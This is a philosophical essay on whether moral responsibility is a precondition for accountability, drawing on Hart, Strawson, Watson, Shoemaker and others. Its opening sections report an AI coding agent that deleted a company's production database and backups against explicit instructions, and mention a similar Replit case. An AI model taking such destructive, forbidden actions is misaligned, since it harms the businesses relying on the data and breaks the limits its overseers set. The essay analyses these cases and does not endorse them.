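# Responsibility as a precondition for accountability, and what it implies for AI systems

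## What responsibility and accountability mean

Moral responsibility is the relation between people and their conduct that makes it appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Accountability is, roughly, having to answer to others for what one did and to face consequences if the answer is inadequate. English speakers often use the two words interchangeably, but many philosophers hold that accountability depends on responsibility, so nobody can rightly hold an agent accountable for violating a norm unless that agent is responsible for the violation. This claim bears on how people treat small children, animals and people with severe mental illness, and now also on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act with little supervision.

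On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the data and the backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless a user explicitly asked for them (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). TechRound reported that rental customers arrived to collect cars and staff could not match them with a booking. Railway recovered the data within days. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it produced what he called a written confession, which included the words "I decided to do it on my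 own" (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*). Nine months earlier, an agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database against explicit instructions and made a similar admission (Nolan, 2025).

Suppose one of the rental businesses wants someone to answer for its lost bookings. It could turn to PocketOS, Railway, Anthropic or Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Crane blamed Anysphere, and blamed Railway even more. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, and he replied that the agent had found the access by itself. The business could also turn to the agent, which had already confessed. Whether that confession counts as answering for anything depends on what responsibility and accountability are.

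### Breaking a norm

Norms are moral, legal and social standards for conduct, and a norm violation is a breach by someone to whom the standard applies. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used dogs and infants to show that a creature can kill a person without committing murder. A dog that kills someone breaches the standard in the thin sense that its conduct fails to match it, but this isn't murder because the law of murder does not apply to dogs.

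Feinberg thought that a norm itself determines who can violate it, much as the law determines who can conduct a marriage. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2008) objected that nothing would then rule out a norm under which only babies were responsible agents. Gardner argued that norms can regulate only those they can guide, and that being guided by a rule requires the ability to treat it as a reason, even if only as a child does when pointing to the rule to answer "why did you do that?" A statute that declared babies responsible would at most instruct officials to treat them as if they were.

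If Gardner is right, the idea of a norm violation already includes some responsibility. The deletion at PocketOS plainly breached the agent's instructions, but the agent violated a norm only if those instructions bound it as norms and were not merely inputs that shaped its output. The agent's statement that it had violated its principles cannot settle this, because the statement is also an output. Contracts and the law, by contrast, bind the companies involved whatever the agent is.

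### Hart's sea captain

The word "responsible" has several senses, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used most of them in one story, which Deborah G. Johnson reproduces in *Responsibility*. A ship's captain is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He spends the voyage drunk and is responsible for the wreck that kills them. He is rumoured to be insane, but doctors consider him responsible for his actions. He insists that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court finds him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court finds him responsible for the lives and property lost. Hart identified four senses of the word from such uses.

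| Sense | Meaning | The captain | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Having brought an outcome about, whatever one knew, intended or could control | His drinking or, as he has it, the storms | The agent's command, among other causes |
| Role | Tasks and duties that come with a position | The safety of passengers and crew | PocketOS's duties to its clients; the agent's assigned task |
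| Liability | Being open to penalty, or to a duty to pay | The findings of the two courts | Whatever the companies owe under contract or law |
| Capacity | The psychological abilities that responsibility requires | The doctors' opinion | Assumed in the people involved, disputed in the agent |

Causal responsibility has few requirements, so even a storm can have it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI and suggests a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. At PocketOS, the agent's command meets this test, as do the access that let the command through and the hosting arrangement in which one call could erase the backups along with the data. If any one of these had been missing, the rest would not have produced the same loss.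 A list of causes therefore leaves the rental business with too many candidates to hold accountable.

Porter and colleagues distinguish between tasks and duties when discussing role responsibility. An engineer can assign a task to an AI system, but they hold that the system cannot have duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

Liability can arise without anyone doing wrong. Gardner's example is an insurer that must pay for storm damage even though the storm violated no norm. Hart came to think that being responsible in the liability sense means meeting a certain range of the conditions for punishment or blame, mostly psychological ones, on the assumption that the others hold. On this view, someone can be responsible without being punishable. That would explain how a manager can say "I take responsibility for this" and leave open whether any consequences will follow.

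Blameworthiness draws on the other senses of responsibility. On Johnson's analysis, a person is typically blameworthy if they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. A driver who has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and crashes has caused the crash but is not necessarily to blame for it. At the end of Hart's story, the captain is alive and morally responsible for many deaths. The precondition claim is mainly about this moral sense of responsibility.

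### Being responsible and being held responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that to *be* morally responsible is to have certain powers and capacities and to act in a way that arises from them. To *hold* someone responsible is to respond to them in ways that would be appropriate if they were responsible, usually with blame. Either can happen without the other, since a culprit may escape all blame and a crowd may blame an innocent person. Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, observes that philosophers have mostly asked who is responsible and for what, although holding someone responsible also needs explaining.

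Gardner also finds "held responsible" ambiguous. "The court held her responsible" can mean that the court concluded she was responsible, or that it made her so by imposing a duty. Courts and parliaments can impose a duty to pay, but on Gardner's view they cannot give someone the ability to act for reasons and to explain their actions by those reasons, any more than they could give someone eyesight. A legislature could therefore assign the cost of a deleted database to almost anyone, but doing so would not make software a responsible agent.

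Much of holding someone responsible is emotional. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson called emotions such as resentment, indignation and guilt *reactive attitudes*. They respond to the regard that people show one another, so a bruise inflicted out of contempt provokes far more resentment than the same bruise caused by accident. Strawson never strictly defined the class, and when Jonathan Bennett tried to define it more precisely, Strawson replied that it did not seem to him to matter if no strict definition was available.

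People usually drop these attitudes in response to two kinds of plea, whose standard names come from the philosopher Gary Watson. An *excuse* removes a responsible agent's blame for one act. For example, someone might flip a switch and cause an explosion they had no reason to expect. Others can still demand due care of them, but they did not flout that demand. An *exemption* places the agent outside blame altogether, because nobody could reasonably make the demand of them. Strawson's examples include children, people with certain severe psychological disorders and people who lack any moral sense. He thought that others take an "objective attitude" towards them and think about how to manage, treat or train them.

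Gardner argues that people who offer an excuse explain themselves by reasons and so assert their standing as responsible agents, whereas a plea of infancy denies that standing. Lawyers do not always distinguish excuses from denials of responsibility. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, lists being unconscious alongside being mistaken about the consequences of one's movements, though an unconscious person was not acting for reasons. A person can also lack responsibility for some actions but not others. A man with a compulsion who has checked a locked door twenty times and goes back again may not be responsible for that, yet be fully responsible for how he speaks to his neighbour on the way.

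People described the deletion at PocketOS in ways that fit each of these patterns. Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", which would aggravate the offence if a human employee had done it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the deletion as a mistake by an agent that had misinterpreted a routine task, which a human could offer as an excuse. Anyone who answers that Cursor is only software is claiming an exemption, and if that claim is sound, the other two descriptions are irrelevant.

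Philosophers usually name three conditions that a morally responsible person must meet. The first is control. For example, if A shoves B and B topples onto C, B knocks C over but does not control the movement. The second is knowledge, which the person at the switch lacked. The third is moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Theorists dispute how much of each is necessary, and whether an AI system could have any of them is a separate question.

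### The many meanings of accountability

"Accountability" has a less settled meaning than "responsibility". *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reports that Marcel Kaba's review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. Usage varies beyond that field too. The political scientist Lindberg counted well over 100 subtypes and usages in the literature he reviewed. Several languages, including French, German, Spanish and Japanese, have no exact equivalent of the English word. In the United States Congress, 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term between 2001 and 2006 had "accountability" in their titles, but most of them hardly used the word again.

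Whether responsibility is a precondition for accountability can depend on how the two words are used. Many businesses plan projects with a chart that lists, for each activity, the people "responsible", who do the work, and the one person "accountable", who has the final say. In this usage, one person is routinely accountable for what others are responsible for, so the precondition claim looks false. Anyone arguing for or against the claim has to specify which sense of accountability they mean, and two senses matter most.

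### Moral accountability

Watson's essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) is the usual source for the moral sense. One face is *attributability*. Conduct is attributable to a person when it expresses their own values or character. For example, a cruel remark that comes from settled contempt for others reveals something about the speaker, and people can judge the speaker by it. The second face is *moral accountability*, which involves a person's relation to other people as well as to their own conduct. Others can make moral demands of the person and blame or sanction them for failing to meet those demands.

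Treating a wrongdoer harshly raises a question of fairness that attributing the act to them does not. Watson considers a wrongdoer whose squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop any respect for the standards at issue. The cruelty is his own and so attributable to him, but it may be unfair to hold him accountable in the full sense. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy summarizes Watson's view by saying that a person is accountable for an action if others can fairly sanction them for it.

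A third notion, *answerability*, means that others can properly ask a person to give reasons for what they did. The philosophers who favour it tie it to the capacity for evaluative judgement, since it makes sense to demand a justification only for what a person's judgement could have governed, which excludes a sneeze, for example. Scholars of government use the same word for an official's duty to explain their actions on request, which is part of accountability in its other main sense.

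### Institutional accountability

The institutional sense comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist, can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum such as a court need not employ the actor or have delegated any power to it.

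The relationship has three phases. In the information phase, the actor reports what it did and, after a failure, tries to justify its conduct. In the debate phase, the forum can question whether the report is adequate or the conduct legitimate. In the judgment phase, the forum approves or condemns the conduct, and often imposes a sanction. Publishing documents for anyone to read does not count as accountability in this sense, because no particular forum has to examine them. Nor does consulting the public before a decision, because accountability here concerns past conduct.

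Scholars have disagreed over whether the last phase must include possible consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without the power to impose formal penalties, and because forums sometimes reward actors. Lindberg objects that "sanction" never meant only punishment and that the terms "actor" and "forum" rename an old idea. Their disagreement is mostly about wording, since Lindberg's analysis also includes a right to demand justification and a right to sanction.

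Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, adds that many writers, particularly in America, use "accountable" to describe a virtue, a willingness to act openly and fairly. A company can have that virtue without having to answer to any forum, while a secretive company can still be brought before a court. The rental business in the PocketOS case needs the mechanism more than the virtue. It can demand an explanation from PocketOS, question it, and seek compensation or take its business elsewhere. Crane's exchange with the agent resembled the first two phases, but it is much less clear what consequence the agent could face.

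Watson treats accountability as one aspect of responsibility, so in his sense the claim that accountability requires responsibility can seem true almost by definition. Bovens defines accountability by seven elements without mentioning fault, control or knowledge, so an actor may have to account for something it was not to blame for. But one of those elements is that the actor is *obliged* to give its account. If Gardner is right that norms bind only those whom they can guide, even this sense of accountability requires an actor that norms can guide.

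## The claim stated exactly, and the arguments for it

An exact statement of the precondition claim needs four variables. Let A be an agent, N a norm that applies to A, V a violation of N by A, and R a response to V, such as blame or a fine. The claim is then:

*For any A, N, V and R, it is appropriate to hold A accountable for V by means of R only if A is responsible for V.*

"Only if" makes responsibility a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. A person can be responsible for a violation even though a particular critic lacks the standing to blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two such critics, the meddler, who intrudes on other people's affairs, and the hypocrite, who commits the same violation without repenting. Many theorists accept a stronger principle, that a person is responsible for something if and only if it would be appropriate to hold them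 responsible for it. David Shoemaker calls this "something of a platitude" in his 2020 survey, *Responsibility*. The precondition claim is half of that principle. It leaves open whether people are responsible because it is appropriate to hold them responsible, or the reverse, and Strawson's readers disagree about this.

The claim also requires A to be responsible for the violation itself, not just to be a responsible agent. Suppose a pharmacy mislabels a vial as 1 milligram per millilitre when the drug is ten times as strong. A nurse reads the label, does the arithmetic correctly and gives the patient ten times the prescribed dose. Nothing about the vial could have alerted a careful nurse.

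The nurse is a responsible agent and is responsible for giving an injection. She is also causally responsible for the overdose, which violated the rule that nurses give the prescribed dose. But she blamelessly believed she was following the rule, so she has an excuse and is not morally responsible for violating it. The precondition claim therefore rules out holding her accountable for the violation. A weaker claim that required only that she be a responsible agent would not rule this out.

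### How the claim changes with the response

Macnamara's everyday examples of holding someone responsible range from a teacher giving detention for lateness to a wife speaking sharply to her husband about a kitchen he had promised to clean. She also asks whether unvoiced resentment should count. How plausible the precondition claim is depends on which responses R includes.

If being accountable only means being asked for reasons, the claim is false. The hospital can properly ask the nurse why she gave that dose before anyone knows whether she was responsible for the error, and her answer helps the hospital find out. Asking does presuppose that she can give reasons because, according to *Should Care Robots Answer?*, treating someone as answerable partly consists in regarding them as an appropriate person to ask for a justification. People can also demand reasons without accusing anyone, as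 in one of Watson's examples, where a partner says, "You seemed so distant last night. What's up?"

The claim is much more plausible for blame, at least when blame takes the form of resentment or indignation. Shoemaker argues that hurt feelings are harder to classify. Suppose someone gives a present to a person they consider a good friend. The recipient thinks of the giver as an acquaintance, has no room for the present, and justifiably throws it away. The giver later sees it in the rubbish and may be hurt, and the recipient may owe an apology despite having shown no ill will. If hurt feelings are a way of holding someone responsible, responsibility of this kind requires neither control nor knowledge. Shoemaker thinks theorists who exclude hurt feelings for that reason are assuming the concept of responsibility they are supposed to be investigating. A defender of the precondition claim can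 answer more simply that R covers only responses to a violation, and the giver can be hurt without accusing the recipient of violating anything.

Punishment deliberately harms a person, so it may require more of the person than blame does. Some philosophers hold that in a deterministic world, where earlier events settle every action, nobody could deserve blame or punishment, but it would still be appropriate to criticize people morally. *Accountability, Answerability and Freedom* (2016) argues that none of the reasons given for this difference is compelling. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, thinks that the most basic disagreement in Shoemaker's survey is about the role of deserved harm. If he is right, people who agree that punishment requires responsibility may still mean different things by "responsibility".

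The claim is weakest for compensation, which the patient needs whether or not anyone was at fault. The law sometimes imposes strict liability for that purpose. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two consequences that should follow when a forum condemns an actor's conduct: sanctions on the actor and redress for the people harmed. A hospital can provide redress without anyone condemning its conduct. A fine is meant as a penalty, so the arguments for the precondition claim apply to it more directly.

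### Fairness

R. Jay Wallace developed the best-known argument from fairness in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). In outline:

1. Holding people accountable for a violation exposes them to sanctions, including the harm of moral blame.
2. It is unfair to expose people to sanctions for violating a norm if they could not reasonably have complied with it.
3. People who are not responsible for a violation could not reasonably have complied.
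4. So it is unfair to hold them accountable for it.

The nurse's case shows why the second premise needs the word "reasonably". She was physically able to inject a tenth of the volume, and would have complied with the rule if she had done so by chance, but she had no way of knowing that she should. A reprimand would penalise her for failing to do something that no careful nurse would have done. Wallace himself relies on fairness mainly to explain exemptions. He explains most excuses by arguing that moral obligations govern people's choices, so a person who harms someone through blameless ignorance has not breached a moral obligation.

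Critics attack the first premise. The patient might resent the nurse for years without telling anyone, and the nurse would then suffer no sanction that could be unfair. Shoemaker goes further in *Responsibility* and argues that even openly angry blame aims at acknowledgement rather than pain. He imagines demanding that someone who thinks the Holocaust was no big deal watch a powerful documentary about it. The film will cause pain if it succeeds, but the pain is a side effect, like the wear on a car's tyres from driving to the shop for milk. On this view, the pain of blame needs little or no moral justification.

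Wallace's defenders can reply that side effects also have to be fair to the people who suffer them. If the patient's family confronts the nurse in the corridor, their wish for acknowledgement does not make the confrontation fair, because she did not do the kind of thing they want her to acknowledge. Another reply comes from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who thinks resentment includes the thought that the offender deserves to suffer. If so, even silent resentment is a judgement about what someone may justly undergo. But this description of resentment is contested, and without it the fairness argument covers punishment and openly expressed blame but not private blame.

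### Communication

Watson described the reactive attitudes as "incipiently forms of communication". Michael McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) develops the comparison by dividing a responsibility exchange into stages. Someone does something morally significant, another person responds with blame, and the first person then gives an account of the conduct, perhaps with an apology. Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) similarly treats holding someone accountable as making a claim on them that they could recognise as legitimate. The shared argument is:

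1. To hold people accountable is to address a moral demand to them.
2. Addressing a demand to people makes sense only if they can understand it and respond to it as a demand.
3. People who are not responsible cannot do this.
4. So holding them accountable makes no sense.

The conclusion is about whether blame makes sense, so the argument does not depend on whether blame hurts. A parent who lectures a newborn about its selfishness is not being unjust to the baby, but the lecture has no point as a demand.

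Several philosophers reply that blame can be a form of protest. Protest may be legitimate even when the wrongdoer cannot understand it, since it can also affirm to the victim and to bystanders that the treatment was wrong. McKenna answers that a sufficiently impaired agent cannot take even the first step in the conversation. On his view, such an agent's conduct does not come from a will with the kind of moral quality that blame responds to, so there is nothing to protest, though there may be much to regret. Watson later took a less strict view, allowing that a seriously impaired person might do wrong of the kind relevant to blame and still not be accountable for it.

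Macnamara questions the first premise for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that blame calls on people to recognise the moral significance of what they did, rather than expressing a demand. The argument still holds on her account, because calling on someone to recognise this also presupposes that they can.

The communication argument is harder to apply to the nurse. She fully understands the demand for care and can respond to it, so the third premise is false of her. The argument supports exemptions for people who are not responsible agents, but it does not by itself explain why a responsible agent's excuse should succeed. When the nurse tells the patient that the label was wrong and that she had checked it, the patient should stop blaming her. To explain why, we have to look at what the patient would be accusing her of by blaming her.

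### Fittingness

Fear represents its object as dangerous, and it is unfitting when the object is harmless. Some philosophers think resentment works in a similar way:

1. An emotion is fitting only if it represents its object accurately.
2. Resentment represents its target as having shown ill will or too little regard for someone.
3. People who are not responsible for a violation did not show ill will or too little regard in committing it.
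4. So it is unfitting to resent them for it.

This argument handles the nurse's case well. The patient's injury is real, but it reveals no indifference on the nurse's part, so the patient would be mistaken to resent her, even without telling anyone. The argument therefore also covers private blame, to which the argument from fairness is hard to apply.

The case for the third premise depends on what resentment represents. Peter Graham holds that it represents someone as having violated a moral requirement of respect. Rosen holds that it represents the person as having shown an objectionable pattern of concern, and that it includes the thought that they deserve to suffer. Jada Twedt Strabbing's version adds that the person could have acted with a better will. If these additions are wrong and resentment attributes only ill will, the third premise is open to counterexamples. For example, a man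 taught from childhood by everyone around him to despise outsiders may treat them with real contempt. Resentment would then represent him accurately even if he isn't responsible for failing to see that he is wrong.

Rosen's and Strabbing's additions exclude at least some of these cases, but they make the argument less independent. Rosen's version relies on the fairness argument, because he thinks it would be unfair to sanction someone who could not recognise the reasons for complying with a moral requirement. Other philosophers suggest that there are two emotions here, a simpler resentment in which we see someone only as a wrongdoer and a more complex one in which we also see them as able to have done better. If so, the precondition claim might hold only for the more complex one.

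The argument is also limited because fittingness does not settle what people should do. A joke told at a funeral can be funny even though laughing would be wrong, and a threat of dismissal might improve a hospital's safety record even though anger at the staff would be unfitting. The argument applies to punishment only if punishment also expresses condemnation, as Feinberg held. A suspension that condemned the nurse for carelessness would then convey something false. The argument need not apply to a bill for the cost of treatment, since a bill need not condemn anyone.

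### Deterrence

Jeremy Bentham defended excuses without appealing to desert. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argued that all punishment is in itself an evil, and that governments should inflict it only to prevent a greater one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Punishment is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes.
2. Punishment prevents harm by threatening people who might otherwise violate a norm.
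3. The threat cannot influence people who are insane, who act unintentionally or who are blamelessly mistaken about what they are doing.
4. So punishing such people causes suffering for nothing.

No threat could have prevented the nurse's mistake, because she already believed she was giving the right dose. Hart replied that Bentham's conclusion does not follow. Bentham had shown that the *threat* of punishment has no effect on people with excuses, but *punishing* them might still influence everyone else. Some people break the law hoping to fake an excuse later, and a legal system without excuses would remove that hope. A hospital that dismissed every nurse who gave a wrong dose, whatever the cause, might make its other nurses check vials more carefully.

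A follower of Bentham can answer that the suffering and fear such a policy caused would outweigh its benefits. That may often be true, but it makes the nurse's protection depend on how the harms and benefits add up. Hart preferred to defend excuses on the ground that they let people predict from their own choices whether the law will punish them, and so plan their lives with some confidence. He valued this for its own sake, even when it makes the law a less efficient deterrent.

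More recent theorists justify the practice of blame by its effects but judge individual cases by rules about what the person did. Manuel Vargas, for example, argues that practices of praise and blame can make people more sensitive to moral reasons. Under such a practice, people blame the nurse only if she is at fault, not to produce a good result. In *Responsibility*, Shoemaker doubts that this is enough. If good effects justify the rules, then a rule that permitted blaming innocent people would be justified whenever it had better effects. An absolute ban would avoid this, but people would then have to follow it even when breaking it did more good, which is a standard objection to rule utilitarianism.

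The deterrence argument therefore supports the precondition claim only conditionally. The moral philosopher Moritz Schlick would have avoided this problem by redefining responsibility. He thought that asking who is responsible is the same as asking whom it would be useful to punish or reward. This definition makes the precondition claim true of useful punishment, but only because "responsible" no longer means what the nurse means when she says she wasn't responsible.

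### Whether attributability is enough

Fairness and fittingness protect the nurse best, and both depend on how her conduct relates to her own attitudes and abilities. Watson held that conduct must be attributable to a person before others can hold the person accountable for it, but that attributability is not always sufficient. Attributionists think it is sufficient. In their view, others can hold a person accountable for an action that reflects the person's own judgements about what matters, even if a terrible upbringing shaped those judgements.

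Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that attributionists had conflated three distinct conceptions of responsibility. On his account, something is attributable to people if it comes from the deep commitments that explain how they act. They are answerable if others can assess the reasons they take to justify what they did. They are accountable if others can sanction them, by expressing resentment or something harsher, for flouting the demands that define a relationship.

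Shoemaker separated attributability from answerability with the example of a serial killer's mother who cannot stop caring about her son, although she judges him worthless. Her love reveals something important about her, but Shoemaker thought it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. He separated answerability from accountability with two stories about George and Martha. In one, George ignores Martha's hints every year and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, for their anniversary. She is privately disappointed and eventually stops hinting. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker held that Martha finds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

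Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply with the same main title, defends a single kind of responsibility, answerability. She doubts that the mother's love is without reasons. A mother who had given up her son at birth and never seen him again would probably not feel it, which suggests that it responds to their shared history, though Smith admits that she cannot prove this. Her stronger objection is that Shoemaker's test for attributability is too broad. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can explain much about someone's motives and relationships, but most people do not consider the person responsible for the condition. If someone called Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital and then learned that Joe has a severe form of the disorder, they would probably take the word back. Smith concludes that even judgements of character presuppose that the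 person is answerable for the attitudes behind them.

Smith also changes the anniversary story so that Martha, after years of carnations, loses her temper and asks George why he bothers. George is the same man doing the same thing, so it would be strange if her outburst changed the kind of responsibility he bears. Smith places disappointment, resentment and rebuke on a single continuum. How far Martha may go depends on how serious George's failure is, on their relationship and perhaps on her own conduct. Smith adds that legal punishment may have further conditions.

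Her version of the story is a good reason not to infer kinds of responsibility from the victim's reaction. But it does not refute the theory in Shoemaker's 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, which relies on differences between agents. In this theory, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns their judgement, and accountability concerns their regard for others, which Shoemaker thinks requires a capacity for empathy. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, one person may have some of these capacities and lack others, and so be open to some responses but not others. Someone who can weigh reasons but cannot empathise might be answerable for a cruel act without being accountable for it.

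On Smith's view, people who are answerable for a violation are responsible for it in the only moral sense there is, and any further objection to blaming them concerns the ethics of blame. Shoemaker thinks different responses have different preconditions, so what "responsible" means in the precondition claim would depend partly on R. His version would be trivial if it said only that accountability requires accountability, but it also specifies a capacity that the accountable person must have, which is regard for others. Smith and Shoemaker should agree about the nurse, since giving the overdose reflected neither a judgement that the patient's safety was unimportant nor a lack of regard for the patient.

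### Separating everyday blame from institutional rules

Institutions often want someone to answer for a failure before anyone has established fault, and sometimes when nobody was at fault. Fleisher, Cibralic and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that this is legitimate because accountability is distinct from responsibility. Responsibility practices are the everyday practices of praise and blame. Accountability frameworks are organised systems within particular groups or institutions that use rules to encourage or sanction behaviour. They argue that such frameworks can provide moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot, and that organisations often have good moral reasons to adopt them.

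For example, if a company's AI system causes harm, the company's rules may require the chief executive to answer questions, apologise and leave her post, even if she did everything anyone could reasonably expect of her. People who know they will have to answer for a failure have a reason to take extra care, and the public knows whom to ask. *Organizational and Moral Portraits of Responsibility* (2022) separates organisational from moral accountability on other grounds. It describes people with moral impairments who respond poorly to moral demands but effectively to the demands of an organisation, which uses procedures, benefits and sanctions where moral accountability relies on emotions.

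Vierkant (2026), in *Does Accountability Require Agency?*, sees a difficulty in the proposal by Fleisher and colleagues. Fleisher and colleagues say that people must have some connection to an event before others can hold them accountable for it, so it would make little sense to choose an unrelated citizen on another continent. They also reject punishing everyone in an organisation for one failure, because staff would find it unfair and morale would suffer. Vierkant asks why a connection should matter if good effects justify a framework and a policy without one would work. Fairness cannot easily answer this. If it means giving people what they deserve, the framework is no longer independent of responsibility. If it only means following the rules, collective punishment is fair whenever the rules provide for it.

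Some collective penalties seem acceptable. In basketball, accumulated fouls have consequences for the whole team, including players who committed none. When a company pays compensation, its cleaners may miss a pay rise even though they could not have prevented the harm. Vierkant thinks that penalties without blame have a limit, and that dismissal can be appropriate where prison would not be. He suggests that involvement may matter because holding people to account can help them do better in future, and this is more likely to work on those who were involved. But he adds that this explanation would blur the line Fleisher and colleagues want to draw between frameworks and responsibility practices.

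Their distinction narrows the precondition claim without refuting it. As Vierkant notes, most philosophers use "accountability" for the sanctions that fit blameworthy conduct, and a rule requiring a blameless executive to resign does not show that such sanctions would fit her. In the institutional sense, the claim is false if it means that every accountable person must be morally responsible for the violation. But the fairness argument still applies wherever a framework imposes real losses. The executive accepted a well-paid post that carried this risk, which at least partly answers that argument. A hospital that suspended the nurse under a rule covering every wrong dose would need a stronger justification.

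### What does not follow when an agent is not responsible

The nurse has an excuse, but she still breached a norm. The hospital's rule required the prescribed dose, and the patient received ten times as much. Without a breach, she would have had nothing to excuse. Wallace would say that she breached no *moral* obligation, but she still broke the professional rule, and the hospital has good reason to record that. If Gardner is right, animals and infants are different because the norm never applied to them.

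Other people may also be accountable for what happened. Under Carolina Sartorio's principle of derivative responsibility, people who are responsible for one thing are also responsible for what it causes, provided they meet the relevant conditions of knowledge. Suppose a pharmacist skipped a required check on the labels. The pharmacist is responsible for the wrong label, could have foreseen that a nurse would rely on it, and so is responsible for the overdose. The nurse's excuse helps to identify the pharmacist because it explains where the error came from. But an excuse does not guarantee that someone else is to blame, since the label printer might have failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

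Institutions can plan for such cases by assigning duties in advance. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* assumes that software cannot answer for its own output, so it gives the manufacturer, the deployer and the regulator different obligations to respond when something goes wrong. They have these obligations even if they are not at fault.

The precondition claim restricts only responses that hold an agent accountable for a violation. People have many other reasons to act towards an agent who is not responsible. Derk Pereboom, who rejects the idea that anyone deserves blame, still accepts measures that protect potential victims, repair relationships or help people improve morally. PocketOS could revoke its coding agent's access to the production database without deciding whether the agent was responsible for anything. The hospital could take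 the nurse off medication rounds while it searched for other mislabelled vials, and train her to use a scanner that might catch the next one. But these measures are justified only while they serve their purposes. If the hospital kept her off the rounds after finding the last mislabelled vial, it would need a reason other than her part in the overdose.

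## Whether being held responsible can come before being responsible

The precondition claim seems to imply that people must first be responsible before others may hold them accountable. Some philosophers have argued instead that holding people responsible comes first, either because to be responsible is to be a proper target of that practice or because people become responsible through it. These philosophers are discussing moral rather than institutional accountability.

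Philosophers call an account of responsibility *response-independent* if it treats responsibility as a fact that blame merely detects, and *response-dependent* if it holds that people's responses help to make someone responsible. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, compares the first view to the colour red and the second to fashion. People pick out red things by how they look to human eyes, but whatever makes a tomato look red is in the tomato whether or not anyone sees it. White knee-socks become fashionable only when the people who set fashions approve of them. One person can be wrong about either, and everyone could be wrong about an object's colour in odd lighting, but the people who set fashions cannot all be wrong about what is in fashion.

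### Strawson's argument and its readings

The response-dependent view usually draws on P. F. Strawson, who was trying to settle a dispute about determinism. Those he called optimists thought that blame and punishment would be justified even if determinism were true, because both regulate behaviour usefully. Pessimists replied that a guilty person must deserve blame, and that this requires a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson agreed that the optimists had left something out, but he thought it was the reactive attitudes rather than a special kind of freedom. People demand some goodwill from one another, and in his words "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes".

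He added that no theory could make human beings give up these attitudes, and that the whole framework "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compared the framework to reasoning from experience, which people can refine but never chose to begin. According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, some readers think the argument relies on people being psychologically unable to give up the attitudes, while others think it relies on the point that nobody can use concepts that a practice constitutes to support or criticise that practice as a whole.

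If nothing outside the practice of holding people responsible can justify it, then independent facts about who is responsible can't justify it either. Gary Watson drew this conclusion, writing that for Strawson "the explanatory priority is the other way around" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, people understand what being responsible is through the practice of making demands and reacting when others ignore them, and they do not hold one another responsible because they are responsible.

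Strawson probably did not go this far. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, point out that he never used the phrase "holding responsible" and never explicitly reversed the order. He also wrote that people adopt an objective attitude towards a severely deluded man because they see him as incapable of ordinary relationships, and that incapacity sounds like a fact about the man. Watson also says that regarding people as responsible just is being prone to react to them in these ways, which McGeer notices is ambiguous. It could be a correct account of *regarding* people as responsible but not of their *being* responsible.

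### Whether a whole community could be mistaken

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza raised the best-known objection to the stronger reading. They imagined a world in which nobody held women or members of minorities responsible, and another in which people held those with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. They argued that people in both worlds would be mistaken. If being responsible depended only on a community's practice, no community could be mistaken about who is responsible.

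McGeer recounts a similar case from the sixteenth century, in which a French lawyer named Barthélemy Chassenée defended the rats of Autun, whom a court was trying for stealing grain. He won, but none of his arguments questioned whether anyone could properly accuse a rat. If responsibility were like fashion, and the people of Autun all accepted such trials, the rats would have been responsible agents. A determined defender of the view can accept this and reply that the trial seems absurd to us only because we have absorbed our own culture's norms. This reply is hard to refute without assuming the point in dispute, that some agents really are responsible and others are not.

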